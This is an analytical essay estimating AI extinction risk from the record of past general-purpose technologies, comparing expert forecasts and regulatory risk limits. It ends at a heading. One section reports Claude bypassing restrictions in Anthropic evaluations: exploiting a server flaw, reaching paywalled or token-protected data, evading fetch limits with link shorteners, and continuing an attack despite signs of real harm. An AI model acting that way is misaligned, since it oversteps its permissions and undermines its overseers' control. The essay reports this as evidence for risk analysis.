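Some researchers have tried to avoid the dispute by finding evidence that does not depend on human survival. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) asked how often cosmic disasters destroy planets. They argued that Earth's survival for billions of years proves little, since observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They could, however, use the fact that Mercury, Venus and the other planets have not collapsed into black holes, because in most scenarios people would still be here to notice if one had.

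The exception is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming, so Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation instead. If vacuum decay were common, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, before it reached them. Earth formed late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded from this, with 99.9 percent confidence, that such disasters strike a given place less than about once in a billion years.

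*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, a reply from the same month, pointed out that formation dates provide no information about disasters that strike only existing planets, because a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first 4 billion years as one that formed early. This is a sound objection to using the method generally, but the method still works for vacuum decay, which would also stop new planets from forming.

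For technologies, the equivalent evidence would be a sample of other civilizations, including ruined ones, and nobody has found any. Tegmark and Bostrom say their bounds generally do not cover human-caused disasters, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes. They make an exception for particle accelerators, because cosmic rays produce similar collisions naturally and far more often. Few general-purpose technologies have a natural counterpart like that.

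Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used human survival directly as evidence, then tested how much observer selection might bias the result. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate from natural causes is μ, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). Humanity would have been only a tenth as likely to survive this long at a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year as at a very low rate, and only a millionth as likely at 1 in 14,000. They treat the first figure as a modestly confident bound and the second as nearly certain. The rule of three, with years as trials, gives a bound between these two, 3 in 200,000, or about 1 in 67,000 a year.

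To test for bias, they supposed that humans could study their own past only after some further step, such as developing language or science, and took it as given that humans had reached that step. In most of their models, this barely changes the bound. If the step takes a million years on average and extinction usually comes within 1,000, a few species will still take the step, but almost all of them will do so within their first few thousand years. Those species will look back on a short past, so a past of 200,000 years is still strong evidence against such a high extinction rate. With a single step that can happen at any time, the bound less than doubles, however slow the step is.

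The bias becomes severe only if the step takes a nearly fixed time. If no species could do science until it had existed for 200,000 years, every scientist would find that their species had survived at least that long, and this would not be evidence of a low extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing evidently varied. The bound also agrees with fossil evidence that is less affected by selection bias, including the survival times of other mammals and the frequency of mass extinctions.

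Thomas thinks even this correction is unnecessary. Humans had to survive long enough to become observers, so the fact that they did is evidence about the extinction rate. The test leaves out this evidence because it takes that fact as given. When he includes the evidence, the terms for becoming an observer no longer depend on the extinction rate, and he gets the original bound again.

None of this bounds the risk from technology, because modern inventions have existed for almost none of the 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Cuban missile crisis. If Kennedy was right that the odds of nuclear war were at least one in three, and only one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious bound.

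### Near misses and smaller disasters

Disasters that leave survivors also leave a record, so observer selection hides few of them. In the model of Ćirković and colleagues, the true chance of an event is at most 1/*Q* times what survivors estimate, where *Q* is the chance that humanity survives it. If humanity had a 90 percent chance of surviving an eruption, the true chance of such an eruption would be at most 11 percent higher than survivors' estimate. The difference is practically zero for wars and epidemics that killed a few percent of the world's population, like those in Steinhardt's count.

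The record of near misses is therefore evidence even for people who refuse to count their own survival. Suppose that in the 2,000 worlds each technology is as likely to cause a near miss, killing most of humanity, as to cause extinction. About 616 of the 786 surviving low-risk worlds would have had no near miss, compared with about 5 of the 80 surviving high-risk worlds. Given survival, the probability of finding no near misses is therefore 78 percent in a low-risk world and 6 percent in a high-risk one. The likelihood ratio is about 13 in favor of low risk, slightly more than survival itself provides.

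None of the 24 technologies has nearly killed everyone, which survivors can count as evidence that the risk is low. The strength of this evidence depends on the assumption that near misses are about as common as extinctions. If a technology would either do no serious harm or kill everyone at once, as Teller feared the first nuclear explosion might, survivors would see no near misses even if the risk were high.

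### How far the two numbers survive

The 4 percent estimate holds if survivors can count their own survival as evidence, and the case for counting it is strong. The best argument against counting it requires believing in many worlds that all share the same risk, and also choosing a narrow set of observers, which is hard to defend. The estimate still depends on Laplace's prior, but that is a separate problem from observer selection.

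The 95 percent guarantee behind the 12 percent upper bound includes worlds where nobody is left to calculate a bound. In the example of the 1,000 surgeons, the 980 who had complications could still calculate correct bounds. If 1,000 worlds faced the same 15 percent risk from each technology, only about 20 would survive 24 technologies, and anyone who calculated a bound in those worlds would get one that was too low. The guarantee therefore limits how many worlds produce a wrong bound, but not what share of the calculated bounds are wrong. The Bayesian version, 11.3 percent, avoids this difficulty because it makes no claim about repeated trials.

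People who accept only part of the objection could take it as given that humanity lasted until someone was able to ask the question, and count only the technologies since then, as in the fixed-time model of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. Laplace had the mathematics to ask it in the 1770s, when about ten of the listed technologies had arrived. The 14 since then give an upper bound of 19 percent and an estimate of 6 percent. Both are higher than the headline figures, but not by enough to change the argument much.

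Anyone who fully accepts the objection has to discard both numbers and return to whatever they believed before looking at the record. The objection gives no reason to think that the risk is high. Accepting it makes a large difference to someone who started at 50 percent. For someone who started at 1 percent, with a prior equivalent to one extinction in 100 imaginary cases, it changes the estimate by about a fifth of a percentage point.

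## Carrying the result over to AI

The 12 percent upper bound and the 4 percent estimate are for the extinction risk from a technology drawn from the class of general-purpose technologies. They apply to AI only if AI is exchangeable with the technologies on the list. Cases are exchangeable if, before anyone knows their outcomes, there is no reason to expect one to turn out differently from another.

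The cards in a shuffled deck are exchangeable. They differ, but while they lie face down, each has the same 1 in 52 chance of being the ace of spades. Technologies can also carry very different risks and still be exchangeable, as long as nobody can tell which ones are dangerous. Evidence about the risk of a particular technology would be a reason to treat it differently from the rest, just as glimpsing the corner of a card would be.

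People have already seen a good deal of AI. Suppose someone knows what all 25 technologies do (the 24 on the list, plus AI) but knows no history, and hears that one of them ended humanity. If the 25 were exchangeable, that person would give each a 4 percent chance of being the cause. Most people would sooner bet on AI than on the wheel. They would also sooner bet on biotechnology than on the wheel, so the list isn't exchangeable even without AI.

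### Unequal risks

Suppose that 23 of the listed technologies were completely harmless and one carried a 90 percent risk of extinction. Humanity would still have had a 10 percent chance of surviving them all. The 95 percent test rejects only histories that had less than a 5 percent chance of producing a clean record, so it does not exclude this one. It does not exclude any of the others in this table either:

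| Risks of the 24 technologies | Average risk | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 at 3.75% | 3.75% | 40% |
| 23 harmless, one at 90% | 3.75% | 10% |
| 22 harmless, two at 50% | 4.2% | 25% |
| 20 harmless, the last four at 50% | 8.3% | 6% |
| All 24 at 11.7% | 11.7% | 5% |

The top two rows have the same average risk, but humanity is four times as likely to survive when the risk is spread evenly. For any given average, an even spread gives the best chance of survival. The upper bound of 11.7 percent therefore also holds for the average of 24 unequal risks, because a higher average would fail the test even if the risks were equal, and unequal risks would make survival less likely still.

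The 12 percent bound, though, assumes that all 24 technologies carried the same risk. The clean record is a single observation, that humanity has survived, and it limits only the total risk from all 24. At 95 percent confidence, that total was at most 95 percent. The upper bound for any single technology is also 95 percent, because the other 23 might have been harmless.

The history in the fourth row matters most for AI. If technologies become more dangerous as they become more powerful, the early ones would have been harmless and the recent ones risky. Even if each of the last four had a 50% chance of causing extinction, the record would still pass the test, and the next technology would presumably be at least as dangerous. Nothing suggests that lean production was that dangerous, but people know this from understanding factories and could not have learned it from the count alone.

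The chance of a clean record is the product of 24 survival chances, one for each listed technology. AI's own risk is not included, so the chance is the same whether that risk is zero or 90 percent. The record constrains AI's risk only to the extent that AI resembles the listed technologies.

### Traits that AI shares with past catastrophes

Steinhardt's view that the mere presence of a technology cannot raise the risk far above the base rate is reasonable when nothing else is known about the technology. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, he also asked what had caused the worst losses of human life and the extinction of other species. He concluded that a cause must either start on a global scale, as a change in climate does, or have some way to reach that scale. Germs and invasive species spread by copying themselves, while armies and hunters succeed through coordination.

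He argues that AI can do both. Software can copy itself, and training lets it adapt quickly to new data. People evolved to coordinate in groups of about 150, but developers might train AI systems to coordinate in groups of any size. He adds that job losses from AI could cause political unrest, which has often preceded wars and famines.

Steinhardt also counts the clean record of earlier technologies in AI's favor, along with the help AI might give against famine and climate change. But many technologies have had similar benefits, and almost none could copy themselves, adapt and coordinate. He expected AI to add 10 percentage points, from 5 to 15 percent, to the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. That threshold is much lower than extinction, so his 10 points are not directly comparable to the 4 percent from Laplace's rule.

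If self-copying is what matters, the relevant record shrinks to crops, livestock and biotechnology, which all involve things that reproduce. With only these three cases, the upper bound is 63 percent and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 20 percent. None of the three can coordinate as an army does, so arguably no past technology can both copy itself and coordinate. With no cases, the upper bound is 100 percent and Laplace's rule gives its starting figure of 50 percent. Restricting the record to technologies more like AI therefore leaves less evidence about the risk.

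People who prefer the broad class can reply that nobody has yet observed the very advanced AI in question, so anyone who picks a narrower class is assuming things that nobody knows. This is a good reason to treat the narrow estimates as uncertain, but a weaker reason to ignore what is known, which is that existing AI systems already adapt through training and run as many copies.

Steinhardt's study of extinctions is also somewhat reassuring. Most predators do not wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defenses and the predators starve when prey become rare. Extinctions are usually caused by a newcomer that the victims have not had time to adapt to and that can reproduce without them. AI is new, but it still depends on people to make its chips and run its power stations. The protection this gives people would weaken if machines took over those jobs.

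He observes that technology was not a direct cause of most human catastrophes. This partly reflects how historians classify deaths. He notes that disease caused most of the deaths in the European colonization of the Americas, but the disease crossed the Atlantic on ships, and the three-masted ship is one of the 24 general-purpose technologies. The classification does not affect a count of extinctions, but it makes technology look safer in a count of smaller disasters.

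### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) places AI in the same category as electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" for technologies that transformed the economy, so the word does not mean minor. They reject the tendency of both optimists and pessimists to treat AI like a separate species. They intend the title as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat AI.

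*AI as Normal Technology* bases its case largely on control. In passages Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog, it predicts that people and organizations will remain in charge, and that more and more jobs will consist of working with AI and controlling it. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, quotes its claim that keeping AI under control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. The paper also draws on earlier technological revolutions, in which adoption was slow and uncertain. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, people should have time to notice accidents and correct their causes before the systems are widely used.

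Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no reference class can yield a probability of extinction from AI, which would rule out deriving one from the clean record of past technologies. They describe a spectrum of how well past cases predict new ones. Past tosses are an excellent guide to the next coin toss, while a car insurer's estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers it uses for comparison. Political events are harder to predict, since a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. They place AI extinction further still along the spectrum. They concede that the difference is one of degree, and that past breakthroughs can still teach qualitative lessons.

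They contrast AI with asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to cause extinction, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them because they can model how the frequency of impacts depends on size. AI has no comparable record of smaller catastrophes from which to extrapolate.

The two positions are compatible, because AI could resemble electricity in how it spreads and how people govern it even if the list of past technologies is useless for estimating its chance of causing extinction. But then Narayanan and Kapoor can't use the reassuring 4 percent any more than the alarming figures they criticize. Their optimism has to rest on the argument that people will keep control, and if that argument fails, they have no base rate to support their optimism.

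### The rival reference class

Alexander's comparison of the hundred inventions with the dozen or so early human species that lost out to smarter successors appears in online arguments about AI, sometimes without its source. It comes from *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, his reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody could foresee the effects of printing, fossil fuels or fire, that going ahead with fire was still good, and that people should go ahead with AI too. Alexander replied that if a 100-mile-long alien starship were approaching Earth, nobody could foresee the outcome either, and that this uncertainty would be no reason to relax.

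His rates of "about 0%" for the inventions and "about 100%" for the successor species are both somewhat uncertain. A hundred inventions without an extinction give an upper bound of 3 percent and, by Laplace's rule, an estimate of 1 percent. For 12 replacements out of 12, the same methods give a lower bound of 78 percent and an estimate of 93 percent.

Some of the dozen replacements on the list of successor species, such as that of australopithecus by *Homo habilis*, may not have been catastrophes. Steinhardt warns that a species can disappear from the fossil record by gradually evolving into a new one. The list also includes only humanity's closest relatives. It leaves out chimpanzees, which have lived alongside more intelligent species for millions of years and still exist, although they are endangered.

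A broader reference class gives a lower figure. According to Steinhardt, about 34 percent of mammals went extinct between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4 percent expected at the normal rate. Humans were the main cause in many regions, though a changing climate contributed. He could not establish whether more intelligent species often drive less intelligent ones to extinction.

The biggest difference is that no earlier species designed its successor. People choose how to train AI systems, can test them before release, and can decline to build them. How much protection this gives depends on whether developers can reliably get the behavior they want, which the two sides dispute.

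Alexander does not endorse the rival class. He borrows the name "reference class tennis" for this kind of exchange and says that anyone who uses a base rate should justify choosing it over another. People who cannot decide between the classes can give each a weight. With 90 percent on the general-purpose technologies and 10 percent on the successor species, the estimated risk is 13 percent, of which 9 points come from the successor species. Even a 2 percent weight on the successor species raises the estimate from 3.8 to 5.6 percent, while removing nanotechnology from the list of technologies raises it by less than 0.2 of a point. A small doubt about whether AI belongs on the list therefore affects the estimate much more than the exact length of the list does.

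### Yudkowsky and Soares on earlier technologies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They respond to the comparison with earlier inventions in *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the book's website. They favor most new technology, including nuclear energy and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and they accept some harm to bystanders. For example, they think the world is better off for having industrialized, even though burning coal gave many Londoners lung cancer. They think AI is different because its developers are risking the whole species, in a field too immature for the odds to be good.

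This answer combines a claim about stakes with a claim about probability. Because of the stakes, someone who accepted the risks of coal might refuse the same odds for AI, but the stakes do not make extinction more likely. Only the immaturity of the field affects the probability, and immaturity alone does not distinguish AI from steam engines, which people built for a century before physicists worked out the theory of heat. Engineers could learn from boilers that burst, and AI developers can also learn from small failures. The comparison with steam engines therefore fails only if the first serious AI failure could cause human extinction.

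Yudkowsky and Soares also point to risks that people ignored, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) counters with failed predictions of disaster, from Malthus on population to Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Neither set of examples changes the record of extinctions. Leaded petrol shows that people can overlook harm for decades, and the failed predictions show that a warning is weak evidence when the same person has given it before about something else.

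### Models that work around restrictions

Much of the disagreement depends on whether AI is a tool or something that acts. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which the AI company Anthropic published on October 9, 2026, provides evidence on this question. It describes cases in which Anthropic's model Claude did things on real computer systems that nobody had intended. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that was behind a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

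According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence". When Claude could not finish a task as instructed, it went around the restriction instead of stopping. The company thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the cases.

Claude found its own ways around obstacles while working on tasks that had nothing to do with attacking anything. No steam engine did anything like this. Some engines ran with disabled safety valves, but only because their operators had tied the valves down. A computer virus can get past a defense, but generally by a method that its programmer chose. This difference between AI and the listed technologies is relevant because a safeguard has to be much stronger if the thing it restrains can look for ways around it.

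The incidents are still very far from extinction. Anthropic reports that they had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than earlier incidents in its cybersecurity tests. According to an assessment Anthropic published in September, even in those earlier incidents the models kept to their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to hide what it had done or coordinate with other agents, so coordination, one of the two traits that worry Steinhardt, was absent.

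In a follow-up test, Anthropic edited the record of an incident to add stronger signs that the systems involved were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely but attacked anyway, so its behavior did not depend entirely on believing that nothing was real. But pursuing an assigned task too stubbornly is different from forming a goal of its own, and the incidents provide no evidence of a goal that would require killing anyone.

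### Adjusting the estimate for evidence about AI

Someone who thinks AI differs from the listed technologies can still use the record as a starting point. They would first give AI the same risk as any other new general-purpose technology, ignoring what distinguishes it, and then adjust for the differences. This requires AI to be exchangeable with the others only before anyone considers its particular features.

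The calculation is easiest with odds. A risk of 1 in 26 is the same as odds of 1 to 25 that the technology causes extinction. The evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if AI will cause extinction than if it won't. Suppose that researchers discover something about AI that they would expect to find in half of all lethal technologies but in only 2 percent of harmless ones:

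1. The likelihood ratio is 50 divided by 2, or 25.
2. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 25 by 25 gives 25 to 25, or even odds.
3. Even odds are a probability of 50 percent.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 2,600 technologies that each had a 1 in 26 risk, 100 would be lethal and 2,500 harmless. Fifty of the lethal ones and 50 of the harmless ones would have the discovered feature, so a technology with this feature has an even chance of being lethal.

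The result depends on the starting odds as well as the ratio. The table compares the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior, and with a prior that gave each technology a 1 in 100 risk before the record and carried the weight of one imaginary extinction:

| Likelihood ratio | Uniform prior (odds of 1 to 25) | Jeffreys prior (1 to 49) | Prior of 1 in 100 (1 to 123) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
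| 1 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 17% | 9% | 4% |
| 25 | 50% | 34% | 17% |
| 100 | 80% | 67% | 45% |

A ratio below 1 lowers the estimated risk. If Narayanan and Kapoor could show that people keep control of AI more easily than of earlier technologies, the ratio might be 0.2, which would bring the estimate below 1 percent.

Only evidence that separates AI from the listed technologies should move the odds. The steam engine also spread through the whole economy and put people out of work, so the possibility that AI will do the same has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same goes for most of AI's benefits. A warning from someone who would have given it about any powerful new technology also has a ratio close to 1, however sincere it is.

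Anthropic's report shows how hard it is to choose a ratio, since two people can agree on every detail of the incidents and still reach very different estimates of the risk. Suppose that AI on course to cause extinction would have a 95 percent chance of showing this kind of behavior at some stage. Harmless AI might have an 80 percent chance of showing it too, because any capable system looks for ways to finish its task. The ratio would then be about 1.2, and the risk would rise only from 3.8 to 4.5 percent. If harmless AI had only a 19 percent chance of showing it, the ratio would be 5 and the risk would rise to 17 percent.

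These percentages are judgments, because nobody has a sample of lethal technologies from which to calculate them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe subjective probabilities as feelings dressed up as numbers, and the same criticism can be made of likelihood ratios. The calculation still involves guesswork, but it narrows the question because people have to estimate how surprising the evidence would be if AI were harmless. Research on how AI systems behave can help them make that estimate.

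### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying several ratios is valid only if each one allows for the evidence already counted. Suppose someone assigns a ratio of 3 to each of AI's abilities to copy itself, adapt and coordinate. The product is 27, which raises the risk from 3.8 to 52 percent. But all three abilities may follow largely from the fact that AI is software that can learn. If that one fact accounts for all of them, the combined ratio is still 3 and the risk is 11 percent. Steinhardt's own list included AI's contribution to mass surveillance and engineered pathogens, which he said was arguably double-counting because he had already counted those dangers separately.

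Reassuring evidence can be counted twice as well. The starting odds of 1 to 25 already reflect that none of the 24 technologies caused extinction. Someone who starts from those odds and then halves the risk because "new technologies always turn out fine" has used the same record a second time.

The mistake is harder to spot when the same consideration affects both the choice of reference class and the likelihood ratio. A forecaster might give the successor species a weight of 10 percent because AI can act on its own, which makes the risk 13 percent. Another might use only the general-purpose technologies and give the same fact a likelihood ratio of 5, which makes the risk 17 percent. Doing both makes the risk 42 percent, even though it uses no additional evidence.

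## Comparing the bounds with published estimates and tolerated risks

Published estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction range from below 0.01 percent to above 99 percent. Few of them are directly comparable to the 12 percent upper bound and the 4 percent estimate. Some include outcomes where people survive but permanently lose control. Others cover only the period up to a certain date, or apply only if nobody slows AI down.

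### What the published figures measure

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023. They asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on which of three wordings they used.

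The middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers to the main wording of the question ranged from 0 to 70 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, which may explain part of this disagreement.

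The answers were also slightly inconsistent. When the question was about losing control of AI, 51 percent of researchers put the risk above 10 percent. When it covered every way that AI could lead to the same outcome, 47 percent did, although the broader risk can't be lower. Different people answered the two questions, so the difference may be due to chance.

Kauk put the main question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. He doubts that these are independent judgments, since the models were probably trained on text that included the expert surveys.

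Professional forecasters have given lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists spent months debating superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports upper quartiles of 12 percent for the experts and 1 percent for the superforecasters. The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

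The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a newer panel in May and June 2026. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), defines a catastrophe as AI killing more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Extinction would also meet that definition, so an expert's estimate for extinction should be no higher than their estimate for the catastrophe.

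The updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites forecasts from the website Metaculus. In March 2026, its users put the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

Several current and former employees of AI companies gave higher figures in the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded to a colleague's resignation over similar concerns by saying there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make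 mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

People can easily drop such conditions when they repeat the numbers. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's post correctly but then describes it as a prediction about 2030, which shortens Hubinger's time frame from a decade to about four years.

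In November 2026, Paul Christiano warned of an AI takeover, not extinction. Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) covers his Toronto lectures for Forbes Australia, and *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes their opening, where he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, which is still a weaker claim than extinction.

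Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he put the three-year chance near 50 percent if AI companies take no proactive steps. He also told an interviewer that, without a slowdown, there was a 1 in 3 chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This last figure is the chance of AI having that ability, which it might not use.

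The most extreme figures come from lists of individuals' estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives above 95 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky and below 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and warns that people on its list define doom differently. The claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is conditional on someone building superhuman AI, so it is consistent with a low risk if nobody builds it.

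| Who | Event | Horizon | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | Extinction | By 2100 | 2022 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, median | Extinction | By 2100 | 2022 | 3% |
| AI researchers, median | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Varies with wording | 2023 | 5% or 10% |
| Metaculus users | Extinction or near-extinction | By 2100 | March 2026 | About 3% |
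| Expert panel, median | Over 10% of people killed | By 2100 | May–June 2026 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| Hubinger | Extinction | 10 years | September 2026 | Over 10% |
| Nanda | Extinction | None given | September 2026 | At least 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None given | Autumn 2026 | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | 3 years, without regulation or a slowdown | September 2026 | 70% |
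| Christiano | Takeover | 1 year | November 2026 | About 10% |
| Christiano | Takeover | 3 years, if companies take no proactive steps | November 2026 | Near 50% |

### How much evidence each estimate needs

Someone who starts from Laplace's 1 in 26, or odds of 1 to 25, needs evidence about AI itself to reach a different figure. For 95 percent, which is odds of 19 to 1, the likelihood ratio has to be 19 × 25, or 475. The last column repeats the calculation from the Jeffreys estimate of 2 percent:

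| Estimate | Who gives a figure close to this | Ratio needed from 1 in 26 | Ratio needed from 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Yudkowsky | 475 | 931 |
| 50% | Irving | 25 | 49 |
| 10% | Nanda, Hubinger | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 3% | AI experts in 2022 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters in 2022 | about 1/10 | about 1/5 |
| 0.1% | Someone more optimistic than most superforecasters | 1/40 | about 1/20 |

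The 2022 experts' figure is close to what Laplace's rule gives for any new general-purpose technology, though this doesn't mean that the experts used the rule or that the record confirms their estimate. Modest evidence that AI is more dangerous than the technologies on the list would be enough to raise the estimate from there to 10 percent.

Reaching 95 percent takes much stronger evidence. A single piece of evidence would have to appear in 95 percent of lethal technologies and only 1 in 500 harmless ones. Three independent pieces would also be enough if each were about 8 times as common among lethal technologies as among harmless ones. Yudkowsky and Soares may believe they have evidence that strong, but it has to come from their arguments about how AI works, because the history of electricity or printing doesn't provide it.

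To lower the figure from 1 in 26 to 1 in 1,000, an optimist would also need to find a feature of AI that is 40 times as common among harmless technologies as among lethal ones.

A lower prior also leads to a low figure. If a prior of 1 in 239 is given the weight of one imaginary extinction, the record lowers it only to 1 in 263, or from 0.42 to 0.38 percent. Someone who held that prior would need no evidence about AI to agree with the superforecasters.

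The record alone therefore supports neither 95 percent nor 0.1 percent. Even an upper bound at the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would require about 790 technologies without an extinction, and at the 20th century's pace people would need roughly another 11,000 years to reach that number.

These ratios treat every estimate as the chance that AI ever causes extinction, which understates the ratios for short-term forecasts. If the 3.8 percent risk were spread evenly over a century, only about 0.38 percent would fall in the first ten years, and Hubinger's 10 percent within a decade would need a ratio of about 29 instead of 2.8. Someone who expects AI to advance very quickly would put most of the risk in the next few years, but would need evidence about AI to support that.

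### Risks that regulators tolerate

A 3.8 percent risk is low compared with 50 or 95 percent. Safety regulators usually work with much smaller numbers, but they state them per year or per hour.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep severe damage to a reactor's core to less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The Federal Aviation Administration requires any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived that limit for each type of failure by assuming about 100 such types, which makes the total about one in 10 million per flight hour.

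In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the most that workers should normally face, and 1 in 10,000 as the most that an employer or industry should impose on the public. It considers a yearly risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

A per-technology risk covers a technology's whole future, so the fairest comparison is with a lifetime of exposure:

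| Standard | Limit | Length of exposure | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors, core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 60 years of operation | 0.6% |
| US airliners, all catastrophic system failures | about 1 in 10 million per flight hour | 90,000 flight hours | 0.9% |
| British workers, death | 1 in 1,000 per year | 40-year career | 3.9% |
| British public, death | 1 in 10,000 per year | 80 years | 0.8% |
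| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million per year | 80 years | 0.008% |

For any one person, a 3.8 percent risk of extinction carries about the same chance of death as a whole career in the most dangerous job that British regulators would normally tolerate. Few jobs come close to that limit, and the people who do them are paid adults. Extinction would also kill children and people who never used the technology.

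The 3.8 percent is four to six times the total risk for a reactor or an airliner. That gap is smaller than one would expect from the hourly and yearly figures, but extinction is a far worse outcome than a reactor accident or a plane crash. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 melted about half of a reactor's core and killed nobody, and an airliner usually carries a few hundred people at most.

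Spread over a century, the 3.8 percent comes to about 1 in 2,500 a year, or four times the British limit for the public. Concentrated in ten years, it would be about 1 in 250 a year, or four times the limit for workers. The risk would have to be spread over nearly 400 years to meet the public limit.

Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people die together. The Health and Safety Executive has a separate guideline for large accidents, which says that the chance of an accident killing 50 people at a site should be no more than 1 in 5,000 per year. If the tolerable chance fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed everyone would have to be rarer than about 1 in 830 billion per year. The guideline was written for industrial sites, so this figure illustrates only that regulators become stricter as the possible death toll rises.

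Some standards are much looser. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an article about a survey of experts, reports that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years is "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks. That is about 2 percent a year, roughly 200 times the British limit for the public. A risk well below that threshold could still be unacceptable to most safety regulators.

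### Expected deaths

About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a 1 in 26 chance that all of them die means about 320 million expected deaths. The official death toll of Covid-19 is more than 7 million.

The expected number of deaths, 320 million, is an average of two outcomes, not a prediction. In 25 cases out of 26 the technology kills nobody in this way, and in the other it kills everyone. The figure is based on today's population, although the extinction might come centuries from now, and it leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later.

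Lower estimates still give many expected deaths. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent comes to about 32 million, 0.1 percent to 8.3 million, and LeCun's 0.01 percent to 830,000.

### What the risk would justify spending

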